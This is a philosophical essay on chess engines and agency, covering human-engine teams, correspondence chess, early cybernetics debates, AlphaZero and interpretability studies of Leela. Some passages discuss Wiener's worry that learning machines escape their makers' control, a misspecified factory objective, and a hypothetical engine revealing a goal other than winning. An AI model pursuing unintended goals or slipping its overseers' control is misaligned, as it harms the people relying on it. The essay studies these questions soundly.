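Mirabile knew that he would have White, so he searched a database for Novikov's games with Black. He sorted them by opening and saw that Novikov played the same few repeatedly. Mirabile nearly always began with his king's pawn, and Novikov nearly always answered with one variation of the Sicilian Defence, so Mirabile could limit his research to that variation. He found a 1987 game in which Novikov had defended a sharp line that Mirabile himself had played against somebody else.

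In the 1987 game, White had given up material for an attack. On move 18 he brought a rook to the e-file to pressure a black pawn, but this was slow, and Novikov held the position with a queen move. Mirabile replayed the game with the engine Fritz running in the background. Fritz gave White a much higher score for 18.Rd4, which moves the other rook up the board to attack the pawn at once.

Mirabile knew that engines misjudge some positions, so he entered variations of his own and compared his assessment of the resulting positions with Fritz's scores. Hartmann likens the engine at this stage to a spell-checker, which catches a writer's mistakes but doesn't do the writing. Novikov did play into the line. Mirabile surprised him with 18.Rd4, followed his own preparation until move 21, and won in 44 moves.

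Hartmann rejects giving either Fritz or Mirabile sole credit for the rook move. Fritz found the move first, but it did not pick out the position and could not have sifted through Novikov's games by itself. The case for Mirabile is that Fritz was only his tool and that he had to beat a grandmaster without it, but he did not find the move.

Hartmann bases his own answer on the work of Bruno Latour and Don Ihde, who study how people and technology affect each other. Both discuss a man who picks up a gun. Opponents of gun control say that the gun is harmless in itself, and supporters say that it makes a law-abiding man dangerous. Latour and Ihde think that picking it up changes both the man and the gun, because the man can now do new things and what was an object on a table has become a weapon.

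Hartmann concludes that agency belongs to the whole network that produced the move, rather than to Mirabile or Fritz. He includes the books Mirabile had read, his past opponents, the software developers, the hardware manufacturers and the internet providers. He also credits the network for the moves after the preparation ended, because years of study with engines had influenced how Mirabile played.

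Attributing the move to this network treats very different contributions alike. Mirabile would have downloaded the same games and played the same move with another internet provider, but he might never have considered that move without an engine. Hartmann's reasons for rejecting the two simple answers are more informative than his conclusion because they describe who did what: Mirabile chose the question, Fritz supplied a candidate answer, and Mirabile tested it. One can accept this description without also claiming that a network acted.

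Hartmann asks why we should ignore what Mirabile learned from Fritz when we would credit a human study partner. But if a human coach had shown Mirabile the rook move, we would thank the coach and still say that Mirabile played the game. If we treat Fritz the same way, it gets some credit for the preparation but none for move 30.

Kasparov's career provides better examples of partnership, because ideas came from both him and the computer. While preparing for a match against the program Deep Junior in 2003, he noticed that it would let White win a rook for a minor piece and still rate Black's position as better. After investigating, he concluded that the program had stumbled on a remarkable sacrifice, and he used it to beat Rustam Kasimdzhanov in 2005. In his 1995 title match against Viswanathan Anand, the idea was Kasparov's, and his computer gave the key queen move a poor score until after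 a long analysis.

Hartmann calls Kasparov a cyborg, a mixture of human and machine, because of this work. He says the same about Deep Blue because engineers and grandmasters had shaped it. But humans build every engine, so by that standard even an engine playing alone is a cyborg. The word then no longer distinguishes a player working with an engine from an engine working without a player.

### Whether a connection is enough

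In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, the philosophers Adams and Aizawa open with a joke mocking Clark, in which a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. They accuse Clark and others of assuming that an object is part of a person's mind because she interacts closely with it. The nerve that makes a muscle contract also interacts closely with the muscle, but is not part of it.

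Adams and Aizawa think that whether a process is mental depends on what kind of process it is. They say a mental process must involve content that doesn't come from a convention. A stop sign means "stop" because people agreed that it would, but nobody had to agree on what a driver's thought about stopping means. They also argue that brains handle information differently from the devices we know, which is why a brain can recognise faces in poor light but can't play a DVD. They admit that psychology has no established theory of what makes a process mental, and present their view as the one that current evidence supports.

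Searle thought that an engine's symbols are about chess only because its programmers decided so. If he was right, the engine's search is not thinking by this standard, and connecting the engine to a grandmaster doesn't change that. Someone who believes that the symbols get their meaning by following the rules of chess will disagree.

The objection about coupling is harder to answer, because it doesn't depend on any theory of meaning. Mirabile affected Fritz by entering moves, and Fritz affected Mirabile by displaying scores, but the same kind of exchange takes place between two people who analyse together. Wheeler, another philosopher, distinguishes a mind that relies on outside aids from one that includes them, and says that defenders of the extended mind have to justify the step from the first to the second. Clark and Chalmers justify it in Otto's case by arguing that his notebook plays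 the same role as Inga's memory, but this argument doesn't carry over well to Mirabile. Adams and Aizawa quote Clark's requirement that a person should usually use the resource without the critical scrutiny he would give other people's opinions. Mirabile did scrutinise Fritz's suggestion, so by Clark's standard he treated it as he would a colleague's.

The remaining possibility is that the player and engine form a team. Two people can carry a piano together without either being part of the other's mind, so Adams and Aizawa's objection doesn't apply. But a team's result must depend on both members. If one person only rests his hand on the piano while the other carries it, they aren't carrying it together. Whether a player and an engine are a team therefore depends on what the player adds.

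### From Advanced Chess to freestyle

In June 1998, Kasparov and Veselin Topalov played six games in León, Spain, with computers beside the board, a format Kasparov called Advanced Chess. History of Information records that Kasparov used Fritz 5 and Topalov used ChessBase 7.0, which could call up several engines, and that both could consult a database of millions of games.

In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, Kasparov (2010) recalls drawing 3–3 with Topalov in a match where both players used computers, a month after beating him 4–0 in ordinary rapid chess. He thought the engines had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics. He also found that they let both players concentrate on strategy, although the clock gave them little time to consult the machines.

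Ten games are too few to measure anything precisely, but the change is large and Kasparov's explanation is plausible. However, it concerns only what the engines added to the players. Topalov gained more from his computer than Kasparov did, which made the difference between the two men matter less. No engine played alone in León, so the match could not show whether either man and his engine played better together than the engine would have alone.

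A 2005 "freestyle" tournament on Playchess.com came closer to testing that. People could enter with any combination of teammates and computers, and strong grandmasters took part with several machines each. According to Kasparov, Hydra, a purpose-built chess supercomputer like Deep Blue, was no match for a strong player with a fairly weak laptop. The winners were two American amateurs using three computers at once.

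Kasparov attributes the amateurs' win to their skill in "coaching" their computers to look deeply into the right positions. He concludes that weak players with a good method of working with computers could beat both a strong computer alone and stronger players with a worse method. One tournament can't establish a general rule, and luck may have helped the winners. But the result suggests that in 2005 a human could still help an engine that was much better at chess than she was. She could decide which positions deserved more time, or notice that two engines disagreed and find out why.

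### Correspondence chess

Correspondence chess players can spend days or weeks on a move, and the International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) lets them use engines. The American player Jon Edwards won the ICCF's 32nd world championship, which ran from 2020 to 2022. In *Human Champion of Computer Chess*, Edwards (2023) denied that the best computers had decided the event. He said that his new opening moves and long manoeuvres were "computer checked but human inspired and directed".

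Edwards gives examples in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023). In one earlier game, a book recommended that White castle on move 21, and the engines of the time also favored castling because it would leave White a pawn ahead. Edwards saw that Black could then block the position and draw. He moved a rook instead, aiming for an endgame he judged winning, though the win was too far ahead for the engines to calculate. He won after 77 moves. His opponents could use engines too, so better computers alone could explain such wins only if the difference were large. Edwards did admit that his own machines were very powerful.

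By the time of the championship, this kind of advantage had become harder to convert. Against Sergey Osipov, Edwards planned to lure a black pawn step by step to b3. He needed 37 moves to get it to b5. The next step would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, which leads to a draw under the rules. He tried something else, and the game was still drawn. A clerical error gave him one of the wins that brought him the title.

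The share of draws in world championship finals has risen steeply. The figures up to the 32nd final come from the American correspondence league CCLA. The later ones come from the annual *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2025, 2026), written by the ICCF official responsible for title tournaments.

| Final | Years | Games counted | Draws | Share drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5th | 1965–1968 | 132 | 49 | 37% |
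| 15th | 1996–2002 | 120 | 43 | 36% |
| 20th | 2004–2011 | 105 | 71 | 68% |
| 26th | 2010–2015 | 136 | 112 | 82% |
| 30th | 2017–2019 | 136 | 127 | 93% |
| 32nd | 2020–2022 | 136 | 119 | 88% |
| 33rd | 2022–2025 | 136 | 126 | 93% |
| 34th | 2024– | about 57 so far | all | 100% |

The figures for the two most recent completed finals understate the decline in decisive games. In the 32nd, one competitor lost 13 of his 16 games, so the other sixteen players had at most four decisive games out of the 120 they played among themselves. In the 33rd, all ten wins resulted from the sudden death of a former champion, Aleksandr Dronov. The ten winners drew all their other games and shared the title. By August 2026, players in the 34th final had finished 54% of their 105 games without a win.

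These results fit the idea that humans no longer add anything, a conclusion drawn by an anonymous contributor to the Lichess forum thread *ELO rating*. The contributor reports that another top-level ICCF event had one decisive game out of 137, and that the loser lost it by playing a move that wasn't among the engine's first five suggestions. If that is right, the human made the team worse in that game.

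But draws would also be likely if both players helped their engines a little. Once both sides defend well enough, a slightly better plan no longer wins, so a draw doesn't show that the two teams are equally good. All these games were also between human-engine teams, with no engine playing alone for comparison.

A change in scoring might reveal smaller differences. The correspondence grandmaster Nickel (2015), in *Correspondence Chess*, suggested giving three quarters of a point to a player who stalemates the opponent or finishes with a bishop or knight against a bare king. The Top Chess Engine Championship takes another approach and starts its games from risky, unbalanced openings, as The Spectator explains. A strong correspondence player with an engine could play against an identical engine from such openings, playing each one twice with colours reversed. Nobody seems to have published such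 a test with the current generation of engines.

### Removing the human

Clark and Chalmers's test was to remove the device and see whether the person's performance drops. Another proposed test is to remove the player instead. Under this test, the engine stops being an extension of the player when removing her no longer lowers the strength of play. The ratings below are invented and belong to a single list.

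| Team | Human alone | Engine alone | Together | Engine adds | Human adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player with an older engine | 2500 | 2700 | 2800 | 300 | 100 |
| Player with a modern engine | 2500 | 3600 | 3600 | 1,100 | 0 |
| Player who often overrules a modern engine | 2500 | 3600 | 3400 | 900 | −200 |

All three teams pass the original test, and the modern engine passes it more easily than the old one. By that test alone, an engine would seem to become more a part of the player as she became less necessary. The proposal avoids this result by counting only the first team as a joint player, which is consistent with the piano example.

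Hartmann describes a real case in which people chose the aim but none of the moves. The owners of "Crafty clones", accounts on an internet chess server, let the free engine Crafty play all their games. At times a dozen of these accounts were online at once. Their owners boasted about the accounts' ratings and wins against grandmasters. An owner could decide that his Crafty should play only other computers, but after that it played just as well without him.

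The proposal implies that Crafty was not an extension of its owner's chess, and that seems right, because he had not in any sense beaten a grandmaster. But Crafty could still have been his tool. He ran the program for his own amusement, and it amused him whether or not he stayed to watch, just as a dishwasher still cleans after its owner leaves the kitchen. So the test can show that a person is no longer one of the players, but not that the engine has become an agent.

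The test can also miss what a person contributes by choosing the aim. Suppose a woman who broadcasts chess online wants exciting games, so she sets her engine to prefer sacrifices. The engine now plays worse. Because the test measures strength, and removing her would make the play stronger, it gives her a negative score, even though her choice shows in game after game. If the test measured how well the games served her aim, her contribution would be essential.

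A player can choose an engine's aim without sharing in its work. A passenger who tells a taxi driver to go to the station chooses the destination but doesn't drive, and the driver is an agent working for her. If she takes a driverless train to the same station, she may only be using a machine. She contributes the same thing in both cases, so her contribution doesn't show whether an engine is more like the driver or the train.

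The answer also depends on the task. Mirabile could not bring Fritz to his game, so he needed an idea that he could understand, remember and follow up against an opponent who would soon leave the prepared line. Even an engine a thousand rating points stronger could not have replaced him in the preparation, because he had to play the game himself. Player and engine can therefore still work jointly in preparation after they have stopped doing so in correspondence chess, where the player can send the engine's first choice every time.

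### Who counts as the player

Organisers of chess events have to decide who is playing, and they do so without a theory of agency. FIDE forbids players to consult an engine in games at the board. Chess websites usually have the same rule, and Kasparov mentions that they run programs to detect players who break it. ICCF events allow players to use engines, and in the Top Chess Engine Championship the engines are the competitors. The same version of Stockfish could therefore be illegal help, legal help or a competitor, depending on the event.

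One way to tell whom an organiser regards as the player is to ask which replacement would create a new competitor. A correspondence player who switches from Stockfish to Leela in the middle of a game is still the same competitor. In an engine tournament, changing the engine creates a new entrant, but changing the operator does not. When Dronov died, his opponents received wins, although his computer could presumably have kept producing good moves. ICCF evidently regarded Dronov as the player, rather than Dronov and his computer together. Of these events, only the freestyle tournament made no such distinction, since people, teams and Hydra could all compete for the same prize.

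The rules for games at the board also conflict with Clark and Chalmers's treatment of Otto, because they forbid notes as well as engines. Inga may recall 20 moves of opening theory during a game, but Otto may not read them in his notebook. The rules make it decisive whether information is stored inside the player's head, and Clark and Chalmers thought it shouldn't be. They could reply that a contest can test one ability and exclude others, as a footrace excludes bicycles without implying anything about what counts as travel. That is a good reply, and it applies equally to the other rules, which show what people want from a particular kind of contest but not whether an engine is an agent.

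People who play for pleasure mostly want a human opponent. Twenty randomly chosen active members of Lichess had played an average of 3,662 games against people and 41 against computers. The sample is small, and it doesn't show why they chose human opponents. The strength of engines can't be the whole explanation, because players can set an engine to a level they can beat.

Part of the attraction of playing a human may be that the opponent can be nervous, stubborn or bluffing. In one of their world championship games, Kasparov offered Anatoly Karpov a knight for a pawn, and Karpov declined it. When asked about this later, Kasparov said Karpov had trusted his feelings rather than his calculations. A player who knows she is facing an engine has no opponent's feelings to read and can't unsettle it with a confident sacrifice.

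The preference concerns opponents, and the same players may happily let an engine check the game afterwards. But if they learn that an online opponent used one during the game, they feel cheated, even if he chose the opening and approved every move. By their standards, the engine was playing in his place, not serving as part of his extended mind.

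## Does a machine that outplays its maker stop being the maker's instrument?

Chess engines beat the people who build them, whereas a hammer is no better at carpentry than the carpenter who made it. This difference can make it seem that an engine stops being its designers' instrument once it outplays them. Researchers were already arguing about this in the early 1950s, when no machine could yet play a good game. They mostly agreed that a machine could beat its designer, but disagreed about what that would imply.

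### Getting out more than the designer put in

W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and pioneer of cybernetics (the study of control in animals and machines), published *Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay its Designer?* in 1952. He asked whether a machine could outplay its designer by judging positions better, setting aside the case where it wins by brute analysis, examining more continuations than the designer has time for.

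According to the introduction to *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*, a chapter of Ashby's collected papers, the question also bears on a traditional argument for the existence of God. The argument assumes that a machine cannot show more design than its designer put into it. Ashby thought a machine could show more if its designer built it to use information from its own experience.

In *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier* (1956), Ashby described how such a machine could work. He imagined a critic who says that a device can select only what its designer made it to select, so it can do no more than its designer can. Ashby supposed that medieval engineers must have said the same about power, since no machine worked by a man gives out more work than he puts in. A factory stoker gets round this limit without breaking any law of physics, because he only has to lift the coal into the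 furnace, and the burning coal then turns the wheels.

Ashby thought people could amplify selection in the same way, by choosing something that will do the choosing. He measured selection in bits, counting a choice among N equally likely options as log₂ N bits. Someone who knows two plumbers, Brown and Green, makes a one-bit selection when he decides to ring Green. His secretary then finds Green's number among the 50,000 others in the directory, which is a selection of about 15.6 bits.

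To get a machine that selects more than its designer did, Ashby first needed a source of variation outside the design, such as a noisy vacuum tube. Such variation is easy to supply, because any random sequence contains all the answers if it is long enough. Even a child doodling mathematical symbols will sometimes write a correct equation. The machine then needs a part that rejects possibilities until one meets a condition the designer has set.

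Ashby had built a machine of this kind, called the homeostat, which had to keep four needles steady at the centre of their range. When someone disturbed its connections, it tried new settings until the needles were steady again. Ashby had taken its 300,000 or so combinations of settings from a table of random numbers, without foreseeing which would work.

A chess machine built on this plan would make random changes to the way it scores positions, play some games with each change, and keep the changes that led to more wins. Its designer would have to specify what counts as a win, but he wouldn't have to know how to score positions well, so the machine could end up scoring them better than he could.

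Whether a machine has outplayed its designer in Ashby's sense depends on where it got its standards for preferring one position to another. Counting bits doesn't settle this. Suppose an operator can set a minimax engine either to win or to lose, and sets it to win. That is a one-bit selection. If the engine then plays 40 moves, each chosen from 30 legal ones, it selects 40 × log₂ 30, or about 196 bits. The engine may have achieved this large amplification entirely by the brute analysis that Ashby had set aside.

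### Shannon's program and Turing's minister

Before Ashby, Shannon (1950) described, in *A Chess-Playing Machine*, a program that might well defeat its designer. Shannon added that an annoyed designer could easily change the program to make it play worse. He thought the machine's chief weakness was that it would not learn from its mistakes. The designer in this example can lose every game and still have complete control over how the machine plays.

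Shannon later built a machine, designed with his colleague E. F. Moore, to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board with a chain of pieces. It treated the pieces as positive and negative charges and chose its move from the shape of the resulting electrical field. In a 1953 survey of such machines, Shannon reported that it won about 70% of its games against people when it moved first. It often surprised him by choosing odd-looking moves that he and Moore found to be sound on analysis. But they had thought of the electrical principle themselves, and the machine only applied it. A designer can supply the whole method for finding good moves and still fail to foresee them.

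Alan Turing discussed the question in the same year, in the chess section of *Digital Computers Applied to Games*. He had based a chess program on his own thinking during play, and he called the result a caricature of how he played. Even so, as far as he knew, the popular view that nobody can program a machine to play better than they do was false. He compared it to the claim that no animal can swallow an animal heavier than itself, which he also took to be false. People easily accept both claims because they assume there must be some neat proof.

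Turing thought a machine might beat its programmer by being fast enough to look a move further ahead, or by trying variations in its own method, such as different values for the pieces, and adopting whichever gave the best results. These two routes closely match Ashby's brute analysis and better judgement.

He then imagined that a program had found a new kind of combination that interested its programmer, and asked who should get the credit. He compared the case to a defence minister who orders research into a counter to the bow and arrow, and asked whether the credit should go to the minister or to the inventor of the shield.

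Turing left this open, but most people would credit the inventor. The minister had no idea what the answer would look like, yet the shield serves the purpose he had in mind when he gave the order. One person can find a solution that serves another person's purpose. The inventor is certainly an agent, but that is because he has a life and aims of his own, which he would still have if the shield had failed.

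### What Wiener and Samuel meant by intention

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Science, May 1960), Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who named cybernetics, rejected the common assumption that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. He thought learning machines had made this view obsolete, and argued that machines can and do go beyond some of their designers' limitations.

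Wiener's main evidence came from games. He wrote that the simplest game-playing machine never changes the weight it gives each feature of a position, and an opponent finds its play rigid. A learning machine periodically reviews past games to work out which weights would have best fitted the games that were won. It then plays with the new weights, and tricks that used to beat it may stop working. Wiener reported that such machines could beat the people who had programmed them at checkers after some hours of play and instruction. He concluded that the machines had escaped their makers' "completely effective control".

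Wiener also worried about speed. People might in principle be able to understand everything a machine does, but only long after it has finished. Being able to switch a machine off isn't enough if nobody knows when to do it. He compared this to ataxia, a condition in which a patient's muscles may be sound but he can't stand up because he can't sense his body's position.

Wiener's worry applies to chess even when speed isn't a problem. An operator has full control over the move, since she can take an hour over the engine's proposal and reject it if she likes. But if she is much weaker than the engine, she can't tell which of its moves to reject, so she can't use that control well.

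Arthur Samuel, who worked at IBM, replied in Science that September. Wiener almost certainly had Samuel's checkers program in mind. Samuel had reported in 1959 that a computer could learn, in eight or ten hours of play, to play better checkers than the person who wrote its program, but he did not think this gave it any independence. In a passage quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine has no will and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or subsidiary intentions derived from the programmer's by rules the programmer specified.

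Samuel and Wiener used the word "intention" for different things. Wiener wrote that automation deprives designers and operators of a real understanding of the machine's "tactical intentions", by which he meant the purpose of particular operations, such as giving up a piece on a certain move. Samuel was asking whose purpose the operation ultimately serves. Both men could be right, because the program might give up a piece for a reason that Samuel could not work out, and still do so only because he had told it to win.

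They also agreed that the machine's purpose comes from people. Wiener warned people to be sure that "the purpose put into the machine" was the one they really wanted. An owner who programs his bottle factory for maximum output may go bankrupt before he notices how many bottles he can't sell. The machine has no purpose of its own in this example, and the harm comes from how faithfully it carries out the one its owner stated.

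In an earlier paper, Wiener had said that the danger of machines lay in human stupidity given a material form, not in an independent will. Samuel (1981) endorsed that conclusion in comments he drafted on the paper, and accused Wiener of later developing an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation. But Wiener's later warnings don't require machines to have wills either.

The two men did disagree about whether everything that comes out of a machine has been put in. Samuel had given his program the rules of checkers, a general sense of direction and a list of features that might matter. He had not told it how much weight to give each feature, or even whether the feature was good or bad. He had not put in the weights the program learned if that means he knew them or could have stated them. He had put them in in the sense that they followed from his rules and the games the program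 played. But in that sense, a teacher who explains long multiplication has already told her pupils the product of every pair of ten-digit numbers.

Maurice Wilkes, a British computer pioneer, had taken a more cautious position in 1953, in an article printed just before Shannon's. He thought that someone who writes a simple learning program controls the machine "at one remove", because she foresees in general terms everything a user could teach it. He didn't find this kind of learning very interesting. He wanted a program that could learn things its programmer had never thought of, and he suspected that writing one would take entirely new ideas. Samuel's program falls between the two, because Samuel had thought of the features in advance but not of the evaluations the program derived from them.

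Samuel claimed that anyone who disagreed with him had to believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines. Another possibility is that people have wills and that a will is itself the product of a mechanism. Dennett holds a view of this kind about human intelligence. Samuel's position is also very hard to refute, because he can call a machine's new purpose derived if it came from following the machine's rules and a malfunction if it didn't. He could do this however the machine behaved, so his position tells us little about the differences between machines.

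Wiener's position has the opposite weakness. In his example of a driver whose car hits a wall before she can react, the car has escaped her control, but it is no more an agent than when she was steering. He also compared intelligent machines to a clever Greek slave who ends up dominating his duller Roman master, arguing that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together. That argument holds for the slave because he wants things that his master doesn't want for him. A grandmaster who accepts every move her engine suggests may be just as dependent as the Roman, but the engine's moves are aimed only at the win she asked for.

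### What DeepMind supplied to AlphaZero

AlphaZero is a stronger test of these positions than Samuel's program because its designers gave it much less. They supplied the rules of chess, the layout of the neural network, the search method, the training procedure, and the rewards for wins and penalties for losses, but no list of features. The table compares AlphaZero with two older programs that also beat the people who built them.

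| | Deep Blue | Samuel's checkers program | AlphaZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and goal | Designers | Designers | Designers |
| Method of search | Designers | Designers | Designers, but the trained network guides it |
| What to notice in a position | Designers | Designers | Training |
| How much each thing matters | Mostly designers | Training | Training |

In December 2017, DeepMind announced that AlphaZero had played 100 games against Stockfish, winning 28 and drawing the rest. Critics objected that Stockfish had played with too little memory and a fixed minute for each move, although its developers had designed it to manage its own time and spend longer on some moves. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go through self-play* (Silver, Hubert, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2018) reported a later, longer match under more normal conditions, in which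 AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games, lost six and drew 839.

One can turn these results into differences in rating by reversing the formula for expected scores. If s is the share of the points that a player scores, then

gap = 400 × log₁₀(s / (1 − s)).

AlphaZero scored 64% in its first match against Stockfish, which corresponds to a lead of about 100 Elo points, and 57.45% in the second, a lead of about 52. It was therefore only modestly stronger than that version of Stockfish, which later versions have far surpassed. But it was vastly stronger than any of the people who built it.

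AlphaZero beat Stockfish even though it examined only about 60,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million or so. It must therefore have been better at choosing which positions to examine or at judging them. This seems to be what Ashby meant by outplaying. AlphaZero also learned from the results of self-play, which is roughly what he had proposed.

However, Ashby expected the extra design to come from the machine's experience. According to the introduction to his papers, the true designer of such a machine is its explicit designer together with the environment that sends it information. AlphaZero had hardly any environment in this sense. It played about 44 million training games in nine hours, all against itself. The results depended on the rules, the program and random numbers, and random numbers contain no knowledge of chess.

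One could therefore argue that AlphaZero's judgement is also brute analysis, done in advance and stored in a network. Samuel would have liked this argument. In principle, everything AlphaZero learned about chess follows from what DeepMind gave it, and the training only worked out the consequences.

AlphaZero's judgement didn't come from nowhere, since DeepMind's team gave it the rules of chess, but this doesn't show that the team supplied the judgement. All truths about chess follow from the rules, including those that grandmasters spend their lives discovering. Nobody credits the people who settled the rules centuries ago with Kasparov's sacrifices. Someone still had to work out what followed from the rules, and DeepMind's team didn't do that for AlphaZero.

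Samuel's argument is stronger on the question of the goal. Training changed nearly everything about how AlphaZero played, but not what counted as a good result. DeepMind used the same training method for shogi and go, and each time got a program that played to win the game whose rules it had been given. The team could choose the game without understanding the style of play that would result. Outplaying its designers did not change the program's assigned goal, though whether a goal acquired this way could ever belong to the machine is a separate question.

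### Teaching grandmasters AlphaZero's ideas

Wiener thought that people could keep control of their machines only if their own understanding grew along with the machines' performance. AlphaZero's makers have tried to bring human understanding closer to its performance. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev, McGrath and colleagues (2023) looked for ideas in its network that strong human players lacked, then tried to teach those ideas to grandmasters.

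The researchers looked for patterns of activity in the network that distinguished the line AlphaZero preferred from an inferior one. They treated each pattern as a candidate for what they called a concept. A network contains a great many such patterns, and most are of no use to anyone, so they applied two filters. The first was whether a concept could be taught. They trained a weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated the concept, then checked whether it chose the stronger version's moves in other positions of the same kind. The second was whether the concept was more typical of AlphaZero's games than of games between humans.

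Four leading grandmasters then tried to find the best move in a set of positions that illustrated the concepts. Next, they saw AlphaZero's moves in such positions and the continuations it had calculated. Finally, they tried new positions that illustrated the same concepts. All four chose AlphaZero's move more often in the new positions than in the first set.

Four players are too few to show how well the method would work for others. Some of the improvement may have come from practice with an unusual kind of puzzle, or from learning that AlphaZero's answers tend to be surprising. The score measured agreement with AlphaZero, not success in games. The players learned from examples without a verbal explanation, so it is hard to know whether they acquired the same concept the researchers had found in the network.

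Still, the study makes it less plausible that AlphaZero's method will always be beyond human understanding. That matters for Wiener's argument, because a designer who learns to understand her machine's tactics regains some of the control he thought she had lost. It matters less for whether the machine is an instrument. A grandmaster who learns an idea from AlphaZero will use it to win her own games, as she would an idea from a book or a rival. Even if she doesn't learn the idea, she can still copy the move.

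Like the players, the weaker network in the study learned the concepts and kept playing to win. The training changed how both pursued a goal they already had.

### Independence of method and of goal

An engine's method is independent of its designers to the extent that they did not supply the judgements that guide its play. Superior skill doesn't establish even this kind of independence. Deep Blue could beat everyone who worked on it, although they had supplied most of its evaluation. Shannon's Hex machine could surprise him while playing by a principle that was entirely his own. Concluding that AlphaZero's method is more independent than theirs requires knowing how it was trained. Its win against Stockfish supports that conclusion only because it examined far fewer positions.

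A method can be independent without being good. After its first few thousand training games, AlphaZero still played badly, but its judgements already came more from training than from its designers' beliefs about chess. Likewise, a child who works out her own terrible way of playing shows an independence that a child reciting her coach's opening moves does not.

A machine can develop its own method for pursuing a goal that people set. AlphaZero won games for DeepMind with methods its designers had not worked out, just as people used yeast to make beer for thousands of years before anybody knew it was alive.

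Evidence that an engine has a goal of its own would have to come from something other than its playing strength. Suppose a program trained only to win began prolonging games it had already won to reach kinds of position it had rarely seen, even when this turned wins into draws, and its programmers could find no fault in the code or training that explained this. They would have some reason to think it had a goal besides winning, and the evidence would be just as good if the program were weak enough for them to beat.

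## Does it matter how the engine finds its moves?

Two chess engines can be equally strong even if one works through millions of continuations and the other calculates none. If an agent is anything whose goals explain its behaviour, as Dennett's test suggests, this difference doesn't matter. We can predict both engines' moves about equally well by assuming they are trying to win, so either both are agents or neither is. But someone who thinks an agent has to plan, or to represent the result it is working towards, could say only the engine that calculates is an agent.

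The disagreement was largely hypothetical while all the strongest programs used search. Researchers have since built networks that play very well without search, and have begun to study how these networks work internally.

### Grandmaster chess without search

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues tested how well a program can play without working out any replies. They took positions from 10 million games on Lichess. For every legal move in each position, Stockfish 16 spent a twentieth of a second estimating the chance that the move would lead to a win. This produced 15.3 billion estimates, which would have taken about 24 years to compute one at a time.

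They then trained a neural network to predict Stockfish's estimate from the position and the move alone. The largest version was a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, with 270 million adjustable numbers. The program runs the network once for each legal move and plays the move with the highest predicted chance of winning.

In blitz games against people on Lichess, the program reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level on that site. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, while AlphaZero, searching 400 simulated lines per move, solved 95.6%. The program could not have memorised most of the answers, because only 1.33% of the puzzle positions had appeared in its training.

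The network did less well against other programs. Its Lichess rating against them was only 2299, perhaps because programs don't resign lost games as people do, or because they exploit its occasional tactical mistakes more effectively. In a separate tournament between programs, AlphaZero with search was rated 171 points higher than the network. Stockfish was rated 412 points higher than the network, with the same twentieth of a second per move that it had when it was used to train the network. Under the rating formula, a gap of 412 points gives the network an expected score of about 8.5 points in 100 games against Stockfish.

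It also had trouble finishing games it had nearly won. In one game against a person, a much smaller version of the network could have forced checkmate in three moves, but it played a check that led to mate in five. None of the versions keeps a record of what it was doing a move earlier, so the program could switch back and forth between winning plans until it made a mistake. Ruoss and colleagues dealt with this by consulting Stockfish whenever all five of the network's top moves had a predicted chance of winning above 99%. The program therefore got some help from search, but only in positions the network already rated as won.

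This wavering is partly a result of how the researchers labelled the training data. They recorded every forced mate as a 100% chance of winning, however long it took, so the labels didn't show the network that a mate in three is quicker than a mate in five. Better labels might have removed much of the wavering without adding any search. Someone who thinks agents must plan therefore has less reason to treat the wavering as evidence that the network has no plan.

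The network may also do some searching internally. A transformer processes a position in successive stages called layers, and each layer could in principle carry out a step of a calculation. A small version of the network solved 55% of a set of puzzles with two layers and 81% with sixteen, at the same total size. Step-by-step calculation would produce this kind of improvement, but extra layers can help in other ways too. Finding out whether a network looks ahead requires examining what happens inside it between receiving a position and producing a move.

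### Future moves inside Leela

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues examined Leela's policy network in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024). The network plays at a Lichess rating of over 2600 when it runs once per move without the rest of the engine. It is a transformer with 15 layers and keeps a separate list of numbers for each of the 64 squares. Parts called attention heads pass information from one square's list to another's.

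The researchers wanted positions that were hard to solve without looking ahead. They started with 900,000 puzzles and kept the roughly 22,500 that Leela solved but a weaker network could not. In one example, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn has to take it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If Leela looks ahead, the rook move should affect its choice of the knight move.

To test this, they made a small change to each position, such as adding or removing a piece, so that Leela no longer rated the winning move highly. They ran the network on both versions, then ran it on the original again with the numbers for one square in one layer replaced by those from the altered version. If its choice changed a lot, the network must have relied on the information stored there.

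The square where the player's next piece would land, h4 in the example, was unusually important. Replacing its numbers after the tenth layer typically reduced the probability of the right move by the equivalent of a fall from 50% to 13%. For the most influential of the 61 squares with no special role in the puzzle, the equivalent fall was from 50% to about 37%.

One attention head often passed information from the later move's landing square to the immediate move's landing square. Blocking only that connection meant setting one number out of about 1.5 million to zero. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, this did at least as much damage as lowering the probability the network gave the correct move from 50% to 18%.

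They also trained a simple program to read the player's next move from the network's internal numbers, before the opponent had replied. It was right 92% of the time. The same kind of program was right only 15% of the time on a network with random numbers, so most of the information must have come from what Leela had learned.

The experiments give good evidence that Leela's network sometimes chooses a move partly because of a later move it represents. That is a large part of what people mean by planning. But Jenner and colleagues did not work out the procedure the network follows, and they tested only difficult puzzles that it had solved. They also looked at only one line of play per puzzle, so they could not tell whether the network compares alternatives, as a search does. A network can also represent a later move, such as a rook move to h4, without representing winning as a goal.

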